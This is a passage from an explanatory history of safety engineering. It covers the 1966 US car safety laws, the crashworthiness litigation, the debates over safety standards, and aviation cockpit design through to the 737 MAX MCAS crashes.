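In 1966, Congress made carmakers responsible for building safer cars, four years before it made employers responsible for guarding factory machines. More than 49,000 people had died on American roads in 1965. For about forty years, most safety campaigns had tried to improve drivers and roads, on the assumption that cars were already about as safe as they could be. The 1966 law was based on the idea that drivers will always make mistakes, and that a well-designed car can keep many of those mistakes from killing anyone.

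### The three E's

In 1924 and 1926, Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover held national conferences on road safety. The approach that grew out of them became known as the three E's: enforcement, education and engineering. Ralph Nader, the lawyer who did most to discredit it, complained that enforcement and education were aimed at the motorist, and that engineering was applied to the road rather than the car.

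Carmakers and insurers paid for much of this work, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), a history of the government's role in road safety. Four car executives founded the Automotive Safety Foundation in 1937. President Eisenhower created a Committee for Traffic Safety in 1954 in a letter to the head of General Motors. The committee worked in government offices, but the foundation and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, set up by insurers in 1959, paid most of its senior staff's salaries. The committee's first executive director, William Bethea, said the members "never want to talk about the vehicle".

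The best-known safety group was the National Safety Council, which forecast before each holiday how many people would die on the roads. Nader pointed out that the council could say drivers needed more warnings if deaths exceeded the forecast, and that the warnings had worked if deaths fell below it.

The council replied that the car industry provided only about $414,000, or 14 percent, of the $2.96 million the council spent on traffic safety in 1965. Only 13 of the council's 201 board members worked for carmakers, and it had helped sponsor Hoover's conference, which made 26 recommendations on vehicle design. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that carmakers had bought the council, but it does not show that telling people to drive carefully worked.

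The government's own road engineers had evidence that focusing on drivers would not work well. The Bureau of Public Roads found that almost entirely different drivers crashed each year, so taking everyone with two or more accidents off the road would have had virtually no effect on the next year's total. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) describes a later test of whether messages could persuade people to wear seat belts, in a town with two television cables. Viewers on one cable repeatedly saw professional messages about seat belts, but wore their belts no more often than viewers on the other. Showing the same campaign nationally would have cost about $7 million.

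### The second collision

When a car hits a tree and stops, a driver without a seat belt keeps moving until he hits the steering wheel, the dashboard or the windscreen. This second collision usually causes his injuries, and a designer can soften it without knowing why the car left the road.

What matters most is the distance over which the body stops. The average deceleration is the speed squared, divided by twice the stopping distance. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, and with 1 g as the acceleration due to gravity:

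- a car whose front crumples by 60 cm: 13.4² ÷ (2 × 0.6) ≈ 150 m/s², or 15 g
- a chest that stops within 5 cm against a rigid steering column: 13.4² ÷ (2 × 0.05) ≈ 1,800 m/s², or 183 g
- the same chest if the column gives way by another 15 cm: 13.4² ÷ (2 × 0.2) ≈ 450 m/s², or 46 g

These figures are simplified, but they show why a few centimetres of yielding metal can save a life. A seat belt helps in a similar way by holding the driver to the car, so that he stops as gradually as the car does.

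In 1942 Hugh De Haven, a researcher at Cornell, published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. Someone falling 150 feet lands at about 67 mph, ignoring air resistance, so speed alone could not explain who died. De Haven realised that the outcome depended on how the body stopped and how much force it could bear. John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, then tested how much force he could bear himself. While strapped in, he slowed from 632 mph to a stop in 1.4 seconds, an average of about 21 g, without permanent injury.

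Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had worked on road safety for the governor of New York, brought the argument to a wider public in April 1959 with a magazine article, "Epidemic on the Highways". William Haddon, a doctor who had worked with him in New York, turned the comparison with disease into a method. He argued that injuries, like malaria, have a physical agent. In a car crash, the agent is mechanical energy, which the car carries to the victim as a mosquito carries the malaria parasite. The psychologist James Gibson had reached much the same conclusion about energy three months earlier.

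This mattered for policy because doctors had rarely beaten a disease by asking people to behave better. Haddon explained in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* that polio vaccine worked better than closing swimming pools to keep children away from the virus. He called measures that need no action by the user "passive" and those that depend on repeated effort "active". A padded dashboard is passive, while a manual seat belt is active because the driver must fasten it on every trip.

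### Haddon's matrix for one crash

Haddon later set out the possible remedies in a table, now called the Haddon matrix, which divides an accident into what happens before, during and after it. Suppose a man is driving home in 1964, tired, on a wet night. He misses a bend and hits a tree, and the steering column crushes his chest. Any of these things might have saved him:

| | Driver | Car | Surroundings |
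|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Resting first, or slowing down for the bend | Tyres that grip on a wet road, brighter headlamps | A warning sign, street lighting, a gentler bend |
| During the crash | Wearing a seat belt | A collapsible steering column, a padded dashboard, doors that stay shut | A guardrail, or no tree so close to the road |
| After the crash | Knowing how to slow the bleeding | A fuel tank that does not leak, doors that rescuers can open | A fast ambulance and surgeons trained to treat such injuries |

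The three E's dealt mainly with the top row, and even there they left out the car. The matrix keeps an investigator who has found a tired driver from stopping at the first cell, though it does not show which remedy is best. Haddon thought it applied to any machine, and his own worked example was industrial, with shields for the moving parts and an emergency release for a trapped hand.

### The campaign of 1965 and 1966

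Road deaths rose from 38,091 in 1961 to about 47,700 in 1964. The National Safety Council preferred to count deaths per mile driven, since Americans were driving more. That rate fell from 11.4 deaths per 100 million miles in 1940 to 5.2 in the early 1960s. Nader preferred deaths per head of population, which had barely changed, from 26.1 per 100,000 people in 1940 to 24.9 in 1964. Both figures were accurate, because driving had become much safer per mile but the increase in driving had offset most of that gain. Then the rate per mile began to rise too, reaching 5.7 in 1964, and the council lost its best evidence that the old programme was working.

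Congress began with the cars the government bought. A 1964 law, sponsored by Kenneth Roberts of Alabama, required them to have safety devices chosen by the government's purchasing agency. The agency's list of 17 items included padded dashboards, anchorages for seat belts and impact-absorbing steering wheels. Nader complained that car companies' engineers had been allowed to comment on the final draft, and that the list mostly endorsed equipment the companies already sold as options.

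In March 1965, Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on the government's role in traffic safety. Moynihan, by then at the Labor Department, was an early witness. He had hired Nader as a part-time consultant for $50 a day. Nader's book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, came out that November. In its first chapter, he argued that GM's Corvair, a small rear-engine car, tended to go out of control and roll over. A federal investigation concluded in 1972 that the Corvair handled at least as well as some comparable cars, but the book's wider case about steering columns, dashboards and door latches did not depend on the Corvair.

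The large carmakers at first blamed driver error and poor roads, according to the University of Delaware Library. GM's president, John Gordon, had told a safety conference in 1961 that it was unrealistic to expect cars to be virtually foolproof and crashproof, and defeatist to give up on teaching drivers to avoid accidents. Nader told the senators that even drivers who were drunk or looking out of the window deserved a "second line of defense", as did the people they might hit.

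GM had meanwhile paid private detectives to look for something to discredit Nader. They asked his acquaintances about his politics, his girlfriends and whether he disliked Jews. The day after he testified, two men followed him into a Senate office building. When the committee's staff director heard this, he told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed", as Weingroff recounts in *A Moment in Time* (2021). On 22 March 1966, GM's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a televised hearing. GM later paid Nader $425,000 to settle a lawsuit.

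The scandal helped to strengthen legislation that was already under way. President Johnson sent Congress his proposals on 2 March, a week before GM admitted to the investigation. His bill would have allowed the government to set standards for cars but not required it to. Ribicoff wanted mandatory standards, and Congress agreed. According to a trade newspaper that the Federal Highway Administration quotes, the industry first wanted no bill, then one that would leave the standards largely to the industry and the states. After the bad publicity, it accepted mandatory federal standards. No member of either chamber recorded a vote against the car safety bill.

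Johnson signed two acts on 9 September 1966. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required the first federal standards for new cars by 31 January 1967. The Highway Safety Act required states to run programmes for driver education, licensing, policing and safer roads, or risk losing federal money. The federal government therefore expanded the regulation of drivers on the same day that it began regulating cars. Haddon took charge of the federal programmes created by the two acts, and these later became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

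No single crash led to these laws, as the *Moselle* and Armagh disasters had led to laws on boilers and brakes. People died on the road one or two at a time, as brakemen had, but in far greater numbers, and the victims included voters of every class. The detectives gave newspapers the dramatic story that the crashes had not.

### How a standard tests a steering column

In many older cars, a rigid steering shaft ran from near the front wheels toward the driver's chest. A frontal crash could push it backwards into the driver. Two of the first federal standards dealt with this danger, and both were performance standards.

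Standard 204 limits how far the steering column can move toward the driver. When the car hits a fixed barrier at 30 mph, the top of the column may move back no more than five inches. Standard 203 limits the force on a driver who hits the wheel. The tester fires a block shaped like a human torso at the steering assembly at 15 mph, and the force on the block's chest may not exceed 2,500 pounds for more than a total of three thousandths of a second. A maker can meet this limit with a metal mesh that crumples, a tube that slides into another, or any other design that works.

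Carmakers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and the government buys some from dealers to check. The 1966 Act set a fine of $1,000 for each violation, capped at $400,000 for a related series of violations. For a model that sold 200,000 cars, the maximum came to $2 a car, so the fine was less of a threat than the government's power to ask a court to stop sales. Carmakers also had to tell owners about safety defects.

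Several companies had put energy-absorbing columns in their 1967 models, before the standards took effect. As with safety couplers and covered winches, the law made an existing invention universal. Updated requirements have since replaced parts of the column displacement standard and 13 other rules, and NHTSA removed the obsolete text in June 2026, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

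### Larsen and the crashworthy car

Before the standards took effect, a driver injured by his steering column could only sue. In February 1964, Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism into his head. The car's solid steering shaft began 2.7 inches ahead of the front tyres, so it was one of the first parts to be hit in a frontal collision. Larsen claimed that the design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision.

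GM replied that it had no duty to design a car that was safe in a collision. A federal appeals court in Chicago had accepted this argument in *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), reasoning that cars are not meant to collide. The appeals court for the Eighth Circuit rejected it in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968). The judges reasoned that carmakers know many of their cars will crash, so they must take reasonable care to protect the people inside. The court left a jury to decide whether this design had been negligent, and did not require a car in which nobody could get hurt.

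Most American courts came to follow *Larsen*, and the court that had decided *Evans* did so in 1977. A maker was liable only for the additional harm that a bad design had caused, which experts could find hard to separate from the rest of the harm. But a driver's mistake no longer ruled out a claim against the maker. Complying with a federal standard didn't rule one out either, because under the 1966 Act compliance did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The standards were a minimum for every car, so juries could still consider whether a particular car should have been better.

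### Insurers change sides

Nader accused insurers of knowing for years that particular designs were causing injuries. He said carmakers had even compensated insurers confidentially for some claims, while customers learned nothing. He thought the insurers were indifferent because they made more money from investing premiums than from the premiums themselves. The insurers' institute paid for state safety programmes aimed at drivers, and its president argued that road safety was a matter for the states.

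The charge was not true of every insurer. Liberty Mutual spent $250,000 over ten years designing safer cars with Cornell's aeronautical laboratory. Their second prototype, shown in 1961, had 24 major safety features, including a safer steering assembly, fail-safe brakes and a bar to protect passengers if the car rolled over. Carmakers were hostile to it, but Nader praised Liberty Mutual for building it.

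Car insurers were also in a weaker position than Hartford had been with boilers. Hartford could inspect a boiler and refuse to cover it until the owner repaired it. A car insurer could not get a customer to redesign a steering column, and if it paid for research that made all cars safer, its competitors would benefit just as much. This helps explain why insurers had more to gain from a federal rule than from acting alone, though it does not excuse keeping data on dangerous models private.

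In 1969, Haddon left the government to run the insurers' institute, which began to campaign for safer vehicles. The main fight was over passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic seat belts, which protect occupants without their having to do anything. After years of delay and a brief experiment with seat-belt interlocks in 1974, the Transportation Department ordered passive restraints in 1977, to be phased in starting with the 1982 models. It estimated that they could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

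NHTSA repealed the rule in 1981, under a new president. It had expected many cars to have airbags, but makers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, and the agency argued it could no longer be sure people would use them. State Farm, the largest American car insurer, sued along with an insurers' trade association.

In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled for the insurers in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily, because it had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. Five of them added that the agency had been too quick to dismiss automatic belts. An automatic belt protects people who would forget to fasten an ordinary one, and it keeps working until somebody decides to detach it.

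The court told the agency to reconsider and give proper reasons for its decision, but did not order airbags. NHTSA issued a new passive restraint rule in 1984, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. Insurers had done little to bring about the 1966 Act, but they did a great deal to preserve one of its most valuable standards.

### Whether the standards saved lives

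Death figures alone cannot show what the standards did. Deaths per mile fell after 1966, but they had been falling long before. The rate fell by about 3.5 percent a year from 1940 to 1962, and by about 3.6 percent a year from a peak in 1964 to 1973, when it was 4.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The number of deaths rose to a record 54,589 in 1972 and dropped sharply only in 1974, when the oil crisis brought a national speed limit of 55 mph.

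Travelwest's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon's Matrix, and Road Safety* cites an estimate that federal standards saved 328,551 lives from 1960 to 2002. Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, made the estimate by first measuring the effect of each safety feature separately. For example, he compared deaths in cars built just before and just after a new steering column was introduced. He then estimated how many more people would have died in actual crashes without those features. Seat belts, for instance, reduce the risk of death for people in the front seats by about 45 percent. If 1,000 belted front-seat occupants died in a year, about 1,818 (1,000 ÷ 0.55) would have died without belts, so belts saved about 818 lives.

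Kahane's total estimates the effect of safer cars, and not all of that effect can be credited to Congress. The total includes some features that carmakers adopted before any standard required them, and about half of it comes from seat belts, whose use depends partly on state laws and drivers' habits. The method also assumes that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars.

The economist Sam Peltzman had challenged that assumption in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). A driver may go faster or pay less attention if a crash is less likely to hurt him. If a new design cuts the deaths per crash by 20 percent but drivers have 25 percent more crashes, the number of deaths is unchanged, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Pedestrians would be worse off, because a padded dashboard doesn't protect them.

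Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to model how the death rate depended on factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the share of young drivers. He then projected the rate to 1972 as if the standards had never existed. The actual rate was about the same as his projection. Fewer people died inside cars than he projected, but more pedestrians died, and he concluded that riskier driving had cancelled out the standards' whole benefit.

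But his projection depended heavily on the model, and a small change in the assumed trend could add or remove thousands of deaths. Leon Robertson, a researcher who had worked with Haddon, objected that Peltzman had also counted trucks and motorcycles, which the early standards for cars did not cover. In 1981, Robertson compared vehicles of different ages on the same roads from 1975 to 1978 and estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Robert Crandall and John Graham found in 1984 that people did drive less carefully in safer cars, but that this effect was much smaller than the direct benefit. In a 2003 study of state seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant evidence that people who wore seat belts drove more dangerously.

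Drivers also have to notice a safety feature before they can respond to it by driving less carefully, and few people know whether their steering column collapses in a crash. Peltzman's argument is more plausible for things a driver can feel, such as better brakes, and it is a good reason to count pedestrians as well as passengers. But the evidence for a complete offset is weak, and most later studies point to a large net saving of lives.

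### The 94 percent claim

American officials and companies developing self-driving cars have often said that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. The figure comes from an NHTSA survey of 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007, which the agency summarised in a 2015 report by Santokh Singh. Investigators went to the scene of each crash and chose one "critical reason", usually the last failure before the crash. They assigned this reason to a driver in 94 percent of cases, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the surroundings in 2 percent. In the rest, the reason was unknown.

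Suppose a driver looks down at the radio as another car emerges from a side road hidden by a hedge, and her worn tyres keep her from stopping in time. The investigator would probably code the glance at the radio as the critical reason. The survey recorded other factors separately, but the 94 percent figure leaves out the hedge and the tyres. Heinrich's 88 percent figure for factories had the same flaw of allowing only one cause per accident. Singh warned in the report that the critical reason was not meant as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

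The survey was also about why cars crash, not why people die. Most of the crashes were not fatal, and it left out those between midnight and six in the morning, when drunk driving is common. A better car can prevent nearly half the deaths even if drivers cause nearly every crash. Suppose 100 people in the front seats die without seat belts, 94 of them after a driver's error. Belts would have saved about 45 of the 100, including about 42 of the 94, because they work whoever is at fault.

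Baker and Haddon argued in 1974 that the relative importance of causes should not determine the choice of remedies. An airbag, for example, protects people whether the crash began with a drunk driver, a burst tyre or an icy road. In 2022, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy publicly criticised the Transportation Department for using the 94 percent figure.

Investigators still blame drivers, but they sometimes recommend new rules for cars as well. In March 2026, the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes involving cars with partial automation, which can steer and brake but need a driver to supervise them. According to Covington, the NTSB blamed drivers for relying too heavily on the systems and recommended that NHTSA write safety rules for cars that have them.

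### Automatic emergency braking

Most of the early standards helped people survive a crash, whereas automatic emergency braking (AEB) is meant to prevent one. Cameras or radar detect a car or pedestrian ahead, and if the driver does not respond to a warning, the car brakes by itself. AEB directly addresses inattention, which Singh's report classed as a recognition error. Recognition errors made up about 41 percent of the critical reasons assigned to drivers.

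In 2021, Congress ordered a standard for automatic emergency braking, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024. From September 2029, most new cars and light trucks would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes would also have to engage automatically when the car is traveling at up to 90 mph toward a vehicle or up to 45 mph toward a pedestrian (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). NHTSA estimates that the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

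The test is demanding because the system must detect danger from further away than the car's stopping distance, which is about 48 metres from 62 mph if the car brakes at 8 metres per second every second. If the system is too sensitive, it may brake hard for a shadow or a bridge when another car is close behind.

Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule. In November 2024, the agency clarified how the warnings must work and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but denied the other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The industry's trade association called this "a disastrous decision" and sued in January 2025. The court paused the case while the new administration reviewed the rule.

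On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. In NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, its administrator says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding collisions consistently at high speed and in low light.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance that includes insurance companies, points out that about 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB and that carmakers had more than five years to comply. Both sides may be right about the technology, since installing AEB is much easier than passing this test. The trouble in low light is also a reason for a strict standard, because buyers cannot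 easily tell which cars will stop for a pedestrian at night. If carmakers could have met the original deadline, two more years of non-compliant cars could eventually lead to about 700 more deaths, by NHTSA's estimate.

NHTSA's staff also fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 by January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). The public has 60 days to comment on the proposed delay after it appears in the Federal Register. The September 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA makes the delay final.

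## Aircraft controls, warning systems and the verdict of pilot error

Car designers could accept that drivers would crash and try to make the crashes survivable. People seldom survive when an airliner hits a mountain, so making aircraft safer has usually meant making pilots' mistakes less likely or catching them in time. Some of the best early evidence for this approach came from pilots' accounts of their mistakes, which two psychologists collected for the US Air Force in 1947.

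### 460 mistakes at the controls

Paul Fitts (1949) recalls in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* that before the Second World War, psychologists mostly studied how to choose and train people for machines that engineers had already designed. Fitts and Richard Jones, who worked at Wright Field in Ohio, wanted to know whether the machines were causing the mistakes. Walsh (2022) writes in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* that they gathered accounts of 460 errors in using aircraft controls from interviews and written reports.

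*Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947), their companion study of 270 errors in reading instruments, explains how they collected such accounts. They asked pilots to describe in detail a mistake they had made or watched someone else make. They accepted only first-hand accounts and kept them all anonymous, so a pilot could admit to nearly crashing without risking his career.

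They sorted the control errors into six kinds:

| Kind of error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Moving the flap lever instead of the landing gear lever | 50% |
| Adjustment | Moving a control too far or too slowly | 18% |
| Forgetting | Not lowering the wheels before landing | 18% |
| Reversal | Moving a control the wrong way | 6% |
| Unintentional activation | Knocking a switch with an elbow | 5% |
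| Out of reach | Being unable to get to a control in time | 3% |

Half the errors were confusions between one control and another. *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a newspaper report on an air force study with matching categories, attributes about one error in five to confusion among the handles that control engine power. Confusing the flap and wheel controls accounted for one in eight. In the instrument study, the most common mistake was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, which accounted for 36 of 270 cases.

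Fitts and Jones concluded that better design could eliminate most of the instrument errors and substantially reduce the control errors. Pilots at every experience level made these errors, which suggested that more practice would not be enough. The newspaper nevertheless blamed the pilots in its headline. It quoted Robert Garrett, an accident investigator at the Civil Aeronautics Board, who wanted both standard cockpits and more training.

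Nobody could tell from the accounts how often each error happened. Pilots may have remembered dramatic mistakes better than dull ones, those who died could not contribute, and nobody knew how many times pilots had used each control correctly. But a designer did not need an exact error rate to see that two levers were easy to confuse.

### Knobs that feel different

After landing, pilots raise the flaps, which are wing panels that give extra lift at low speed. A pilot who raises the landing gear instead drops the aircraft onto its belly. During the war, experienced crews kept making this mistake in some types of aircraft, including the B-17 bomber.

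Alphonse Chapanis, an air force psychologist, noticed that the flap and gear controls in these aircraft were nearly identical and sat side by side. In the C-47 transport, the two controls were further apart and worked differently, and its pilots did not make the mistake. Walsh writes that Chapanis fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the gear control and a wedge to the flap control, which virtually eliminated the confusion. She gives no accident counts, and members of an aviation forum discussion, *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, have questioned when the change was made and on which models.

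Experiments provide firmer evidence. In *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, edited by Fitts (1947), Joseph Weitz describes teaching people to operate a set of handles and then rearranging them. People made no more errors than a comparison group whose handles had not moved, as long as each handle kept its own shape and colour. When the handles all looked alike, errors rose sharply.

William Jenkins, another contributor, blindfolded 40 pilots and let each feel a plastic knob for one second before searching for the same shape among 25 on a turntable. They chose wrongly 12 percent of the time with bare hands and 19 percent with gloves. Pilots with more than 1,100 flying hours did no better than those with fewer than 900. In a second test with 22 knobs, Jenkins found a set of eight shapes that pilots never confused with one another.

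The current American rule for airliners is a design standard. *Cockpit control knob shape* (1964), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires cockpit knobs to match the general shapes in a drawing, which shows a wheel-shaped knob for the landing gear and a wedge-shaped one for the flaps. The maker can choose the exact size and proportions.

Light aircraft were slower to change. The NTSB's *Design-Induced Landing Gear Retraction Accidents* reviewed accidents from 1975 to 1978 in which pilots had raised the landing gear by mistake. Beech Bonanzas and Barons made up a quarter of the fleet but had most of these accidents, which made them at least three times as likely as other aircraft to have one. In a 1980 letter, the NTSB listed four design faults for which it had inexpensive remedies. The faults included poorly shaped knobs in non-standard positions and the lack of a guard over the gear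 control.

AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, blames both training and design for the Baron's record. But pilots can only train for the aircraft they have. After a Baron accident in Britain decades later, the AAIB's *Beech Baron 95-B55, G-UROP* (2022) noted that a switch guard and an interlock were available as options, but that the aircraft had neither. The interlock stops the gear from retracting until the aircraft reaches 61 knots and an engine is producing enough power.

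Pilots sometimes move the wrong control even when the knobs are distinctive. In July 2018, the first officer of a Dash 8 airliner raised the flaps instead of the landing gear just after take-off, according to AIN (2026). The aircraft had enough power to keep climbing. Investigators classed the event as human error but said it was not unique to that airline.

### Warning of high ground

Accident boards kept blaming pilots long after 1947. Four Boeing 727s crashed while coming in to land within five months of August 1965. Time's *The 727 Cleared* reported that the Civil Aeronautics Board attributed one, which killed 58 people at Cincinnati, to pilot error and found that the 727 had "no design deficiencies". The pilot had descended too fast. Even if the aircraft handled well, it could have been designed to warn him that he was getting too close to the ground.

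In the early 1970s, engineers developed a ground proximity warning system to do this. It measures the aircraft's height with a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground. A computer combines the height with the rate of descent and the positions of the landing gear and flaps. The system sounds an alarm if, for example, the aircraft is sinking too fast, the ground is rising quickly beneath it, or it is close to the ground without its wheels down.

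On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, another 727, hit a mountain about 25 miles from Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* says the crew had descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was safe. The NTSB blamed the crew's decision to descend, but also traced that decision to unclear air traffic procedures that had led pilots and controllers to misunderstand each other's responsibilities. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, according to AOPA's *Enhanced ground proximity warning systems come of age*. The Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’* reports that a simpler altitude horn first sounded about six seconds before the crash.

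The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a rule requiring the system on 18 December. Airlines had until 1 December 1975 to fit it to large turbine-powered aircraft. In *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025), the pilots' union ALPA credits the disaster with bringing about the requirement, but the FAA could not have developed such a rule from nothing in the 17 days after the crash. The FAA later attributed the rule to NTSB recommendations and studies of earlier crashes. As after Armagh and Chatsworth, the disaster probably sped up a measure that officials were already preparing.

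An often-quoted estimate is that fatal crashes of large passenger aircraft into terrain fell from about 3.5 a year, before the system existed, to about two a year in the mid-1970s. The American deadline came too late to explain much of that early decline, although some airlines fitted the system before they had to. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that people credited the system with substantially reducing such crashes, but that its effectiveness was limited.

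The main weakness was that the radio altimeter measured the distance to the ground directly below the aircraft and could not detect terrain ahead. Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 240 knots, or 123 metres per second, 450 metres above a plain. If it reaches a slope that rises one metre for every four metres travelled, the ground rises towards it at about 31 metres per second, and the crew has about 15 seconds before impact. If the slope rises one metre for every metre travelled, the crew has less than four seconds, and the system needs part of that time to detect the danger. Early versions also gave false alarms, so some crews came to distrust the system, as steamboat engineers had distrusted the Evans guard.

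In December 1995, an American Airlines 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The warning sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The crew applied full power and pulled up, but they had left the speed brakes extended, which reduced the plane's climb.

The improved version, called a terrain awareness and warning system, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and can warn of a mountain about a minute ahead. In 2000 the FAA required most turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats to have it by 2005 at the latest. Potter (2006) called it a "stunning success" in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, a report for a government and industry safety team.

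### Learning before the next crash

About six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA responded by ordering an incident reporting system. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Fitts and Jones had offered pilots a similar arrangement in 1947.

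Aviation also separates investigating accidents from punishing those involved. In 1975 the NTSB became fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. It cannot make rules, so it doesn't have to defend them after a crash. American law also bars litigants from using its reports as evidence in damages suits. International rules likewise make preventing accidents, not assigning blame, the sole purpose of an investigation. Flight recorders help investigators look beyond the most obvious person to blame, even when the whole crew has died.

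Aviation has other advantages that factories and steamboats lacked. A few companies build nearly all large airliners, so investigators of one crash can learn something about thousands of aircraft. A maker must get the regulator's approval for each design before airlines can use it, and the regulator can order a repair to every aircraft of that type. Designers must now predict the mistakes pilots might make with new equipment and redesign it to make those mistakes rarer or less harmful, as FlightGlobal describes, though Boeing got this badly wrong on the 737 MAX.

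### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were nearly new, and the same flight control software had repeatedly pushed their noses down.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When its nose was very high, the engines produced extra lift that made the controls feel too light to meet certification rules. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which swivelled the horizontal tail to push the nose down in those conditions.

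MCAS estimated the position of the nose from the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Lion Air jet, the active sensor read 21 degrees too high. Once the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down as if the aircraft were close to a stall.

Each time it activated, the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software could move the tail by 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilots could stop it with a switch on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

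Pilots could disable MCAS by cutting electrical power to the tail's motor. The manual gave this procedure for a runaway tail, but Boeing, with the FAA's agreement, had left out any explanation of MCAS. Airline crews did not know the software existed until after the first crash.

### Three seconds to react

During certification, Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and begin to correct it within about three seconds. In that time, MCAS would have moved the tail by 0.8 degrees. But in a Boeing simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, according to the House transportation committee's final report (2020). In ten seconds, MCAS could complete its full movement of the tail.

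The assumption about pilots determined how safe the machine had to be. Under FAA guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophic failure must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category for failures that add to the crew's workload but are unlikely to kill anyone. The guidance allows about one such failure per 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could therefore have up to 144 such failures a year, and would be safe only if pilots almost always recovered.

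In September 2019, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the moving tail without simulating the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. The crews had to work out which alarms mattered while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

Money also influenced the design. Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training.

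### The case against the crews and airlines

Boeing and some politicians faulted the pilots. In April 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the crews had not completely followed procedures. Sam Graves, the leading Republican on the House transportation committee, argued that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

Some evidence supported this view. The previous crew of the Lion Air jet had faced the same fault the night before and landed safely after cutting power to the tail motor, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. But they left important details out of the maintenance log, including the shaking control column and their use of the cut-out switches. Indonesian investigators also found that a repair company in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor and that the first officer had struggled with procedures in training. They could not confirm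 that Lion Air's mechanics had tested the sensor properly.

The Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor that moves the horizontal stabilizer, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But they had left the engines at take-off thrust, and at that speed the air pressed so hard on the stabilizer that they could not move it back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 focused on the software. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had caused the dive but complained that the report included too little about the crew's performance.

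The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, covering the design, its certification, maintenance and the crew. If they had been limited to one cause per crash, as in the survey behind the 94 percent figure for drivers, they would have had to leave out the other eight. Better pilots or mechanics might have prevented either crash, but Boeing had designed a system in which one bad sensor could make a flight's safety depend on exceptional piloting.

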